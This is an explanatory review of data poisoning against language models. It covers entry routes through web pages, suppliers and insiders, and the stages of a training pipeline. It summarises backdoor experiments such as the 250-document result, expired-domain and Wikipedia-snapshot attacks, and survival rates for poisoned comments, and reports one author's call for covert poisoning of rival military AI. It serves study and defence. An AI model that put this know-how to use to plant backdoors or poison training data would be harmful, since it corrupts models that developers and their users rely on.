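# Data poisoning through combined routes: web scraping, the supply chain and insiders

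## Data poisoning and the routes by which it enters a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. A language model gets almost all of its behaviour from examples, so an attacker who writes some of them has some influence over the model without breaking into it or the computers that run it. The aim may be general damage, such as more mistakes, or a slant on one subject, such as a preference for one car maker over its rival. It may also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace poisoning in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment with stickers on pictures of stop signs. Language-model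 researchers adopted much of their vocabulary from work on images, though not always consistently.

A harmless example illustrates the terms. A cookery school trains a small model on 10,000 questions and answers about food. A prankster rewrites 50 of them so that the question mentions a blue teapot and the answer ends with a remark about penguins. The trained model gives sensible recipes, but it adds a remark about penguins whenever a question mentions a blue teapot. This behaviour is the backdoor, and the blue teapot is the trigger. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the dataset, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. To measure the attack success rate, the school asks the model 200 new questions that mention a blue teapot. If 180 of the answers mention penguins, the rate is 90%. The school should also ask 200 questions without a teapot to check whether the backdoor activates without its trigger,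 which would make it easy to notice.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rate as Pr[π(T(x)) ∈ B], where x is a test prompt, T(x) is the same prompt with the trigger added, π is the finished model, and B is the set of forbidden behaviours the attacker wants.

Poison rates such as "1%" are hard to compare without knowing the unit and the dataset. If the prankster's examples average 40 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and the dataset's examples average 100, the same 50 examples make up only 0.2% of the tokens. Sanderson and colleagues measure their fine-tuning poison against 4,500 examples of refusals, so a rate of 2% means 90 examples, which is less than 0.4% of the 24,500 examples in the full fine-tuning set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues,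 2026) counts tokens across the whole of pretraining.

### From web page to released model

Most developers who release a model share only the end product. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and its figures give a sense of the scale involved.

The pipeline starts with a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and stores copies. For ordinary pages, the Olmo developers relied on Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes such copies. They took 104 of its releases, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the plain text and dropped pages on blocklists, pages of extreme length, spam, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates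 and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Software then sorted these by topic and quality, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of them, roughly one in eighty of the documents crawled. Much of the reduction came from removing duplicates, so this ratio overstates the chance that any particular text disappears.

For poison on a public page, Graf and colleagues turn this obstacle course into a product of probabilities:

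P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first term is the chance that an outsider can place text on the page, the second is the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction, and the third is the chance that it survives curation. Each term is conditional on the one before. Site owners control the first, and crawl operators and model developers control the other two, so an outsider has little direct influence on the outcome. Some developers also have another model rewrite their web text, and the poison's meaning may or may not survive this step.

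The remaining data goes into pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% from Common Crawl and 14% from academic PDFs that the institute's own crawler collected. Two shorter stages followed on more selective material. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the second trained the model to handle long documents.

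Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt x and an answer y, and adjusts the weights (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce −log π(y | x). This quantity is small when the model assigns y a high probability, so training pulls the model towards whatever answer the file contains. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million such examples.

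Preference training uses pairs of answers, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. In the older method, a separate reward model learns to score answers by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ maps the difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, which the Olmo developers used on 200,000 pairs, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. In both methods, swapping the labels on a pair pushes the language model towards the worse answer. A last stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check or that a judging model rates highly. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same order of stages as *Olmo 3*.

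Datasets are much smaller in the later stages of training. A hundred poisoned items are a tiny fraction of three billion documents, but 0.05% of 200,000 preference pairs. The people with access to the data also change between stages.

| Stage | Outsiders | Suppliers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Authors and editors of public pages | Crawl operators | Staff who choose sources and blocklists |
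| Curation | No direct access | Makers of extraction tools, filters and ready-made collections | Staff who set filters or manage storage |
| Pretraining and midtraining | No direct access | Makers of training software and specialised datasets | Staff who control the data mix and training code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Members of the public whose chats or contributions enter a collection | Publishers of prompts; developers of models that write the answers | Staff, contractors, data labellers |
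| Preference training and reinforcement learning | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning, plus developers of judging models | Labellers; authors of the automatic checks |
| Release | No direct access to the official copy | Hosting platforms; third parties who pass on altered copies | Staff with the right to publish weights |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) divides the stages in this table into pretraining, whose data anyone on the web can reach, and later stages, which require access that arbitrary web users lack. This is right about who can edit the files, but less clearly right about whose words end up in them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations usually gather instruction data from crowdsourcing or open-source communities and struggle to vet it. For example, the fine-tuning set for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning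 model contains 83,054 prompts written by strangers, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The Olmo developers generated the answers using DeepSeek R1, another company's model.

Some data suppliers are easy to overlook. The Olmo developers took their scientific papers with LaTeX notation from the Proof-Pile-2 collection, which had taken them from another collection, RedPajama. Four outside datasets provided the examples of good text used to train the classifier that rated the quality of web pages. A developer can check every page it crawled and still depend on choices made by its suppliers' suppliers.

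Insiders face fewer of these hurdles. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes employees and contractors who could add a few samples directly to a training set, and crowd workers who could mislabel chosen items among many honest labels. Hershkovitz also counts intruders as insiders. It is better to treat them separately, because an intruder with stolen credentials has an employee's access but leaves different traces, and background checks on staff do not stop intruders.

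NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the applications. When a hospital downloads a finished model, everything in the table has already happened at a supplier. A poisoned web page is therefore a web-route problem for the laboratory that trained the model but a supply-chain problem for the hospital, so two accurate reports of the same incident could classify it differently.

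### Poisoned data, altered weights and planted documents

NIST sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls training data can carry out data poisoning, and one who can change the model's weights can carry out model poisoning. An attacker who controls resources that a deployed model reads while it works can carry out indirect prompt injection, in which planted text steers the model's answer. In the cookery school, the first prankster edits the file of examples, the second changes the finished model's weights, and the third puts a note about penguins on a web page that the model consults when somebody asks for a recipe. The third prankster never changes the weights, so the penguins disappear from the model's answers once the page is removed.

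The line between data poisoning and model poisoning is not always clear. Fendley and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks in which the victim runs its own training on data that the attacker has altered, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. They complain that other researchers use "poisoning" alone for either. The distinction matters because a supplier may use poisoned examples to create a backdoor and then give the model away, which NIST classifies as model poisoning. The recipient won't find the poisoned examples by searching its own training data, because they are on the supplier's machines.

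Retrieval is even harder to separate from data poisoning. Hershkovitz lists contaminated search indexes and document stores among the attack surfaces of data poisoning, partly because a developer may later train on what a system has retrieved, which would make planted text training data in the strict sense. This is a fair reason to monitor both retrieval sources and training data, but it also means that lists of poisoning cases need careful reading. A chatbot may repeat a false claim from a page it has just looked up without anyone's training data having changed.

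### What "combined" can mean

Hershkovitz also asserts that adversaries increasingly combine entry routes. Several quite different situations would fit those words.

In the most literal kind of combined attack, one actor uses more than one route for a single goal. Sanderson and colleagues model something close to this in their "single-adversary scenario", where one party poisons both the fine-tuning data and the preference data with the same trigger. This scenario combines training stages but not necessarily routes, since one employee, or one supplier of both datasets, could do it alone through a single route. An experiment on two stages can show that two doses of poison reinforce each other in the model, but not how hard it would be to deliver both. To show that combination makes an attack stronger, the comparison also has to hold the total amount of poison fixed. Otherwise, two doses may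 have a stronger effect than one simply because there is more poison.

In a relay, by contrast, the routes follow one another instead of adding up, because a breach at one supplier gives the attacker a way into the next. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes a relay in which a compromised security scanner, Trivy, led to malicious releases of LiteLLM, a software library that many AI applications use. The attack spread malicious code that exposed credentials, and the report mentions no poisoned training data. A relay can give an attacker access to a place where poisoning is possible, but showing that the attacker poisoned anything, and that the poisoning worked, requires separate evidence for each.

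In the last situation, unrelated attackers poison different parts of the pipeline without a shared plan, and their contributions happen to interact inside the model. Sanderson and colleagues call this the multi-adversary scenario, in which the attackers have different triggers and do not know each other's data, budgets or aims. They also describe attacks as "collaborating" across stages even when a single party planted both. This can mislead, because the word refers to an effect on the model and does not imply an agreement between people. The distinction matters to defenders because arresting one conspirator may break up a joint operation but does not remove poison that an unrelated attacker put in another dataset.

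### Levels of persistence

When people call poison persistent, they may mean that it stays in the web page, the dataset or the model. It can disappear from any one of these while remaining in another.

The simplest way for poisoned text to persist is to stay in its source. A false passage remains on a public page until an editor or site owner removes it, and removal doesn't affect existing copies. The Wikipedia text in the training data for Olmo 3, a model from late 2025, dates from March 2023, so a malicious edit that volunteers reversed in April 2023 could still have been in the data more than two years later. Hershkovitz notes that snapshots in general preserve a bad edit long after the live page is correct. Curation can sometimes remove poisoned text. When the Olmo developers found a cluster of nearly identical web pages, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a corrected page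 could replace an earlier poisoned version, or a poisoned page an earlier clean one, if the two were similar enough to land in the same cluster.

Deleting a poisoned document from a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a model after poisoned pretraining may require retraining it from scratch. Fendley and colleagues define persistence in a model as continued influence on its behaviour under new conditions, which include further training on clean data, defences against poisoning, and tasks the attacker did not have in mind. Testers can observe behaviour, but a model that stops showing a poisoned association may have lost it or may only have learned not to show it under the test conditions.

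### Levels of attribution

Tracing poison back also happens in steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first step is to find which data caused the behaviour. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which starts from a detected attack and works back to the responsible training samples. This requires the training data, so only the developer can attempt it on a closed model, while a full release lets others try. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, offers the model's training datasets for download, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from successive stages of post-training. An investigator could test each checkpoint for the unwanted behaviour, see at which stage it first appears, and search that stage's data.

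The same poisoned document can enter a model's training data by more than one route, so finding it does not reveal how it got there. For example, one of the smaller sources of Olmo 3's training data is FineMath, a third party's selection of mathematical pages from Common Crawl. A web page could therefore have arrived directly from the crawl or through FineMath, and an insider with write access could have put identical text in either dataset. Investigators could distinguish these routes only with provenance, a checkable record of where each item came from and who handled it, and that record has to exist before the incident.

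The actor is harder to identify from the model than the document or the route, because weights and training files don't record who carried out the poisoning. An investigator who knows the document and the route still has to check edit histories, upload logs, domain registrations or payroll records. Even a complete log shows only which account made a change, not who was using it.

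## The main views on combined poisoning

Some national-security authors think that capable adversaries combine poisoning routes, or should, because such a campaign lasts longer and is easier to deny. Some machine-learning researchers worry instead about effects inside the model, where poison from one training stage can strengthen poison from another, whoever planted it. Two more sceptical positions follow from published experiments, although a search found no researcher who defends either in full. The first is that a single route is enough, so adding another brings only cost and risk of detection. The second is that curation and later training weaken most poison, and that nobody has publicly confirmed a combined attack on a major model.

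### Adversaries who combine routes

Hershkovitz makes the broadest case, in a memorandum for a project on foreign influence supported by Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. In this view, governments, armies and companies increasingly rely on data and models they do not control. A conventional cyberattack usually requires access to a protected system, and propaganda requires an audience. Poisoning requires neither, because an attacker can put corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, and ordinary scraping, sharing and fine-tuning can then spread it. An intelligence analyst who never sees the original falsehood may still read a summary by a model that learned it. The poison can also lie dormant until a crisis, so a state can plant it years before needing it.

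The memorandum names many possible attackers and puts states at the top. Their aims include making an enemy distrust its own AI-assisted intelligence, and they can be patient. They break in themselves and also work through proxies, including patriotic hackers, state-aligned private firms and contractors who sell AI services. Proxies have technical skills and a legitimate reason to be in the market, and the state can disown them. Hershkovitz adds that several recent incidents on public model repositories have been traced to such actors, but does not name the incidents.

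Insiders are either employees with a grudge, who tend to do conspicuous damage, or recruits of a foreign service, a rival company or a criminal group, who plant something subtle that is meant to last. Recruits matter most to the argument about combination, because one person can have both trusted access and a state's patience. The other attackers are corporate saboteurs, fraudsters, activists and hobbyists. Attackers also work for one another. States outsource tasks to criminals, companies quietly fund activists, and insiders sell data on the side.

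Hershkovitz writes that adversaries increasingly combine routes, for example using an insider together with scraped pages or a compromised supplier, so that the poison lasts longer and is harder to trace. The likely reasoning is that if defenders clean up one source, the other remains. If different people handle each route, an investigator who looks only at staff records, or only at a supplier, sees just part of the operation. A state that already employs proxies and recruits insiders has the people it would need to combine routes.

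The memorandum offers little evidence, though, that this is happening. It has many footnotes, but none for the sentence on combining routes. The footnote for the passage on collaboration between states, criminals and insiders appears to cite a benchmark of attacks on federated learning, a method in which many devices or institutions jointly train a model. That is an odd source for a claim about spies and criminals. The passage also gives two real examples: NotPetya, a destructive malware attack of 2017 that Hershkovitz attributes to Russian military intelligence working with semi-criminal affiliates, and a group of Wikipedia editors linked to a Chinese Communist Party department. Both show states using proxies, but NotPetya was not data poisoning and the editors used only one route. None of the memorandum's four main case studies combines routes either, and two are research demonstrations.

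Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes a different claim that is often useful to this side of the argument. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay for Articles of War, a forum on the law of war hosted at West Point, Conti urges the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI covertly by combining cyber capabilities with human agents. An agent inside a foreign laboratory, a procurement contractor or a data repository could tailor the poison to its target and keep supplying it, and investigators would find it almost impossible to identify who was responsible. Conti calls a compromised engineer the most difficult and riskiest option, but also the most likely to succeed.

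This is a recommendation, and Conti does not report that any state has followed it. Conti sometimes treats human access as a complement to cyber operations and sometimes as a substitute for them when an intrusion would be too risky or too easy to trace. Only the first use combines routes. Conti and Hershkovitz are also not independent sources, since Hershkovitz's passage on planting agents in foreign laboratories cites Conti's essay.

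Samuel White, a researcher in international law, explains why a state might start so early. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), White argues that poisoning mostly happens before a war, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply, and does its harm later, when the original act is hard for the law to reach. White also warns that military and civilian systems share datasets, so poison meant for a targeting system may end up in a hospital's system. White makes no claim about combined routes, but a cautious state could read that warning as a reason to use fewer of them.

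This account of motive and means is believable. States have run long covert operations through intermediaries before, and nothing about training data puts it beyond their reach. But showing that they *increasingly* combine routes to poison it would require evidence of frequency, and neither Hershkovitz nor Conti offers a count, or even a single confirmed case.

### Training stages that interact

Sanderson and colleagues' argument does not depend on insiders. They start by noting that earlier researchers poisoned either the fine-tuning data or the preference data and studied that stage alone, whereas developers run the stages in sequence, often with data from different third parties.

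Testing one stage at a time can mislead a developer in two ways. Clean preference training may make a backdoor inactive, leading the developer to conclude that it has gone. Or the developer may test poisoned preference data on a model with clean fine-tuning, see little effect and accept the data, although the same data would revive a backdoor in a model that already had one. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". Each attack looks negligible alone, so a developer who relies on separate tests underestimates their combined effect.

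Suppose a prankster edits both the cookery school's recipe file and the ratings that teach its model which answers people prefer. The head of the school tests each file separately, finds nothing wrong and approves both. The finished model then mentions penguins whenever a blue teapot comes up, because the effect requires both edits.

Sanderson and colleagues found effects of this kind in experiments and concluded that security checks of individual post-training stages are unreliable. If they are right, a developer has to test the whole sequence of stages, and a supplier's honest statement that its dataset did no harm in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

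The argument is about training stages, not routes, so it is narrower than the phrase "combined attack" suggests. Sanderson and colleagues leave the interaction between pretraining and post-training poison to future work, although it is the closest laboratory counterpart to Hershkovitz's pairing of scraped pages with an insider. Their joint gains also come from a single attacker working at two stages, so they give weaker support to the idea that poison from unrelated attackers adds up by accident.

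The risk from combined poisoning also depends on how a developer trains the model. Sanderson and colleagues consider reinforcement learning essentially robust to poisoned preference data when it relies on an automatic check, because it then uses no outside preference labels. An insider who could alter the check would be a separate problem.

They defend publishing their paper by arguing that knowledge of how stages interact is more useful to defenders, who have to think about the whole pipeline, than to attackers, who can use known techniques one at a time. This is a fair defence, but they also concede that an attacker may not need to combine techniques, which gives the opposing side some support.

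### One route may be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. They argue that researchers were using the wrong measure when they described the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. That measure made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant while datasets grow, large models become easier targets, because the attacker has more places to put the same few documents.

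*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to a published statement of the one-route view. It describes an attack that needs "no privileged access", in which poisoned pretraining data alone produced a backdoor that survived clean post-training. The hypothetical attacker knows nothing about the model's design or the later training data, and only has to get documents into a large crawl.

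Neither research team asks whether a second route would be worth the added effort and risk, but it seems reasonable to infer that it would not. Each extra route needs another account, supplier or recruit, leaves records, and adds someone who might make a mistake or confess. An attacker with a working web route would take on all of that for little gain. An insider who can write directly to the training set has little use for a web page that the developer may never collect.

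Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement with Hershkovitz turns on. Suppose each route succeeds with probability p, defenders discover each with probability d, and the routes are independent. With two routes, the chance that defenders discover at least one is 1 − (1 − d)². The chance of success depends on how the routes relate:

- If either route is enough by itself, success has probability 1 − (1 − p)².
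- If the attack needs both, success has probability p².

Suppose each route has a 50% chance of success (p) and a 10% chance of discovery (d). Adding a second route raises the risk that at least one is discovered from 10% to 19%. The chance of success rises to 75% if either route is enough, but falls to 25% if the attack needs both. In the argument from persistence, Hershkovitz assumes that either route is enough. An attack in which one stage revives poison from another would need both. These figures also treat the routes as independent, which is generous to the attacker because investigators who find one route may follow it to the other.

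The one-route view is weakest where it moves from "few documents are enough" to "one route is enough". The 250 documents were in the training data because the researchers put them there. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says in its own summary that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material they controlled into a training set, and much less by the number of documents. It notes that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. A second route might therefore be useful because it gives an attacker another chance to get poisoned material into the training data, even if it doesn't make the poison stronger.

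The attacker's aim matters too. The 250-document backdoor made models produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training, and that nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for such behaviour. One route could be enough to disrupt a model but not for the quiet, targeted sabotage that Conti has in mind.

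### Most poison may come to nothing

The search found no one who argues outright for the most reassuring position in reply to the 250-document result, so that position has to be pieced together from the caveats of people who mostly think poisoning is a real danger.

The best support for this view comes from Graf and colleagues, who object that earlier researchers ignored what curation does to poisoned text. When they simulated curation for comments on public web pages, most of the planted text failed to reach the training data. Fine-tuning then weakened the effect of the poison that did, more so in larger models. Souly and colleagues add that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They suggest that further training on clean data may eventually remove a backdoor in some settings.

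Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first. Once the poison is in place, the defender can inspect the dataset, train and inspect the model, and adapt. An attacker who uses two routes has to get past the defences on both, or at least avoid drawing attention on either.

Hershkovitz draws the opposite conclusion from the same situation. Attackers can act with few resources, while defenders need many to detect, verify and repair, and many detectors do little better than chance when poison is rare. Strict filters also remove unusual but legitimate text. Moving second helps a defender who knows roughly what to look for, but it helps much less if the poison resembles ordinary prose and the backdoor doesn't activate in any routine test.

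The researchers who raise these caveats do not dismiss the threat. Graf and colleagues still consider web poisoning feasible, because an attacker can make up for a low survival rate by posting widely enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns developers against assuming that post-training will remove the effects of earlier poisoning.

A more recent challenge concerns the filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined 25 Reddit communities and the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Two of the tools trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves it readable text and code with deliberate errors. They found that public curation software judges a document's format but does not check whether its content is correct, and that output from these tools is already in Common Crawl. They reported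 no effect on any model, so their findings bear on whether poison can get past the filters but not on whether it then works.

The people in this study are also very unlike the patient state services that Hershkovitz describes. The developer of the third tool announces and discusses it in a public forum. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified in communities devoted to the dispute over AI.

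No case of combined poisoning has been confirmed, but this is weaker evidence against such attacks than it seems, because a successful covert attack would also leave no public record. Nor is the lack of a confirmed case a sign of skilled attackers, since the record would look the same if no attacks had happened. Deniable operations do sometimes come to light. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and related attacks, about three years after the malware spread. If states had been combining routes to poison models for several years, one might expect, without much confidence, that at least one case would have surfaced by now.

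### Where the views part

Five disputes run through these positions, and a reader can take different sides on different ones.

- **Whether one route suffices.** The answer depends on whether "enough documents" means documents on the web or documents already in the training set, and on what the attacker wants the model to do. It also depends on whether suppliers and insiders can do things that the author of a web page cannot.
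- **Whether combining adds strength.** A second route could improve the odds of delivery, or it could make delivered poison more powerful. Sanderson and colleagues offer evidence for the second effect between training stages. Hershkovitz's claim needs only the first.
- **Whether poison lasts.** Hershkovitz gives persistence as a reason for combining routes, which matters less if poison from one route already survives. The experiments disagree even on the role of size: the fine-tuning that Graf and colleagues applied removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* grew stronger with size.
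- **Whether anyone can trace it.** Hershkovitz expects extra routes to confuse investigators. The argument from cost assumes that extra routes give investigators more to find. Which effect is larger probably depends on the records that developers and suppliers keep.
- **Whether anyone has done it.** A confirmed case would need evidence that one actor, or several acting together, used at least two routes for the same end and that the poison changed a model.

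## Whether poisoned web pages reach training data and change the model

Before 2023, most poisoning researchers assumed that the attacker could already edit the training set, and measured the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get poisoned data into a web-scale dataset. They found two ways that depended on timing, one using expired domain names and the other using scheduled copies of Wikipedia.

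### Expired domains and scheduled snapshots

Many large image datasets contain only links and captions. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million pictures. Its publisher doesn't distribute the pictures because of storage, privacy and copyright, so developers have to download them from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures from the old addresses. Developers had no easy way to notice the swap, because few datasets included cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes) and most download tools ignored the ones that existed.

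Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in the similar COYO-700M, would cost no more than $60 a year. To find out whether anyone still used the old links, they bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served only error messages and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

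The researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and kept the original captions. The model they trained on this copy gave 60% of the target pictures the wrong label they had chosen. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked on about 90% of targets.

On Wikipedia, volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit enters the snapshots that developers train on only if it is live when the article is copied. The copying followed a public schedule and a predictable order, so a vandal could have edited an article shortly before it was copied. Using records of past edits and reversions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They made no edits themselves,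 and they concede that bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

Dataset maintainers responded to the first problem by including image hashes with six datasets, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back a snapshot until trusted editors had corrected it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

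Checking images against their original hashes also discards usable data, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A developer who requires a match therefore loses most of the images that are still available. LAION's maintainers made the check optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

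Both openings were in sources that an attacker could identify in advance. Most pretraining text, however, comes from general web crawls, and outsiders don't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues found that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the collection behind Olmo 3. For the rest of the web, the risk depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model and how many of an attacker's planted documents reach the training data.

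### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Souly and colleagues answered the first of these questions with the largest set of pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, so the datasets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

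The poison taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the i-th of n tokens, given the tokens before it. An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

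Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If poisoning depended on this share, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that clean data dilutes the poison but larger models learn more from each example, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

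To check that this wasn't peculiar to gibberish, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its weights. The model then needed more of them, perhaps because learning the trigger takes a certain number of separate updates. This helps defenders little, since poison from the web would normally be scattered across many batches.

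Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, and the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

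The number needed does depend on the training settings, though. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to sixteen times its lowest setting, the number of examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with the size of the dataset when the other training settings stay the same.

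The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make agents (models that use software tools) issue a hidden command. No backdoor took hold in fine-tuning with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set, and backdoors commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. The count mattered more than the share here too, but the threshold was much higher than in the language-switching experiment. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to accept a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible facts needed more.

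A model's answers may also change suddenly. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued pretraining existing models on text containing false answers. The models switched abruptly from correct answers to false ones, so a developer who tests a model just before a switch could see little sign of trouble. A higher share of poisoned text in the added data produced more false answers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix is also about 23 times as large as the biggest dataset Souly and colleagues used, and nobody has checked whether the result holds at that size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* measured the growth with model size only in models with 0.6 billion to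 4 billion parameters, trained without a midtraining stage.

The backdoors were also fairly easy to weaken. Further pretraining on clean data slowly reduced the language-switching effect. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues then trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. This test made defence easier than it may be in practice, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct and a real developer might not.

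### What gets through curation

Graf and colleagues studied text that an outsider adds to somebody else's web page. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of these pages with poison averaging 37.5 words. The poison survived text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter, 71.9% of the time.

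The filters that the Olmo developers used then removed most of the remaining pages. General rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of them, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these give 0.055. In the formula for inclusion:

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

This is 0.13%, or about one page in 740. (The introduction to the paper gives a slightly higher figure of 0.15%.)

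The last factor depends mostly on the page around the poisoned comment, because filters judge whole pages. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with poison. When Graf and colleagues used a language model to revise the poison over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had survived, the survival rate did not improve significantly.

The 0.13% is the share of crawled pages through which a comment could reach the training set if somebody had posted on every page with a comment section. It measures exposure and doesn't estimate how much poison is there now. Applied to the 252.6 billion documents the Olmo developers started with, it comes to about 340 million, many of them duplicates. Because an attacker may need only a few hundred documents, no realistic filter could reduce that number to a safe level, but a filter can increase the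 number of pages an attacker has to try. Getting n documents into the training set takes about n/P(include) pages, or roughly 186,000 for n = 250. If a developer removed nine in ten of the comments that now get through, the attacker would need 1.86 million.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. An attacker would probably post only on pages with comments, where the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. At that rate, getting 250 documents included would take only about 6,300 successful posts. But in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the overall figure to 0.03%. Moderation and anti-spam systems, which don't show up in a stored copy of a page, would reduce it further.

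Treating each page as an independent attempt also overstates the attacker's chances, because a rule that catches one copy of a text may catch every copy. Graf and colleagues included a check for duplicate documents, but the Olmo developers also removed repeated passages. The first factor, however, is no obstacle to someone who owns the pages, such as the operators of the pro-Russian Pravda network of news sites.

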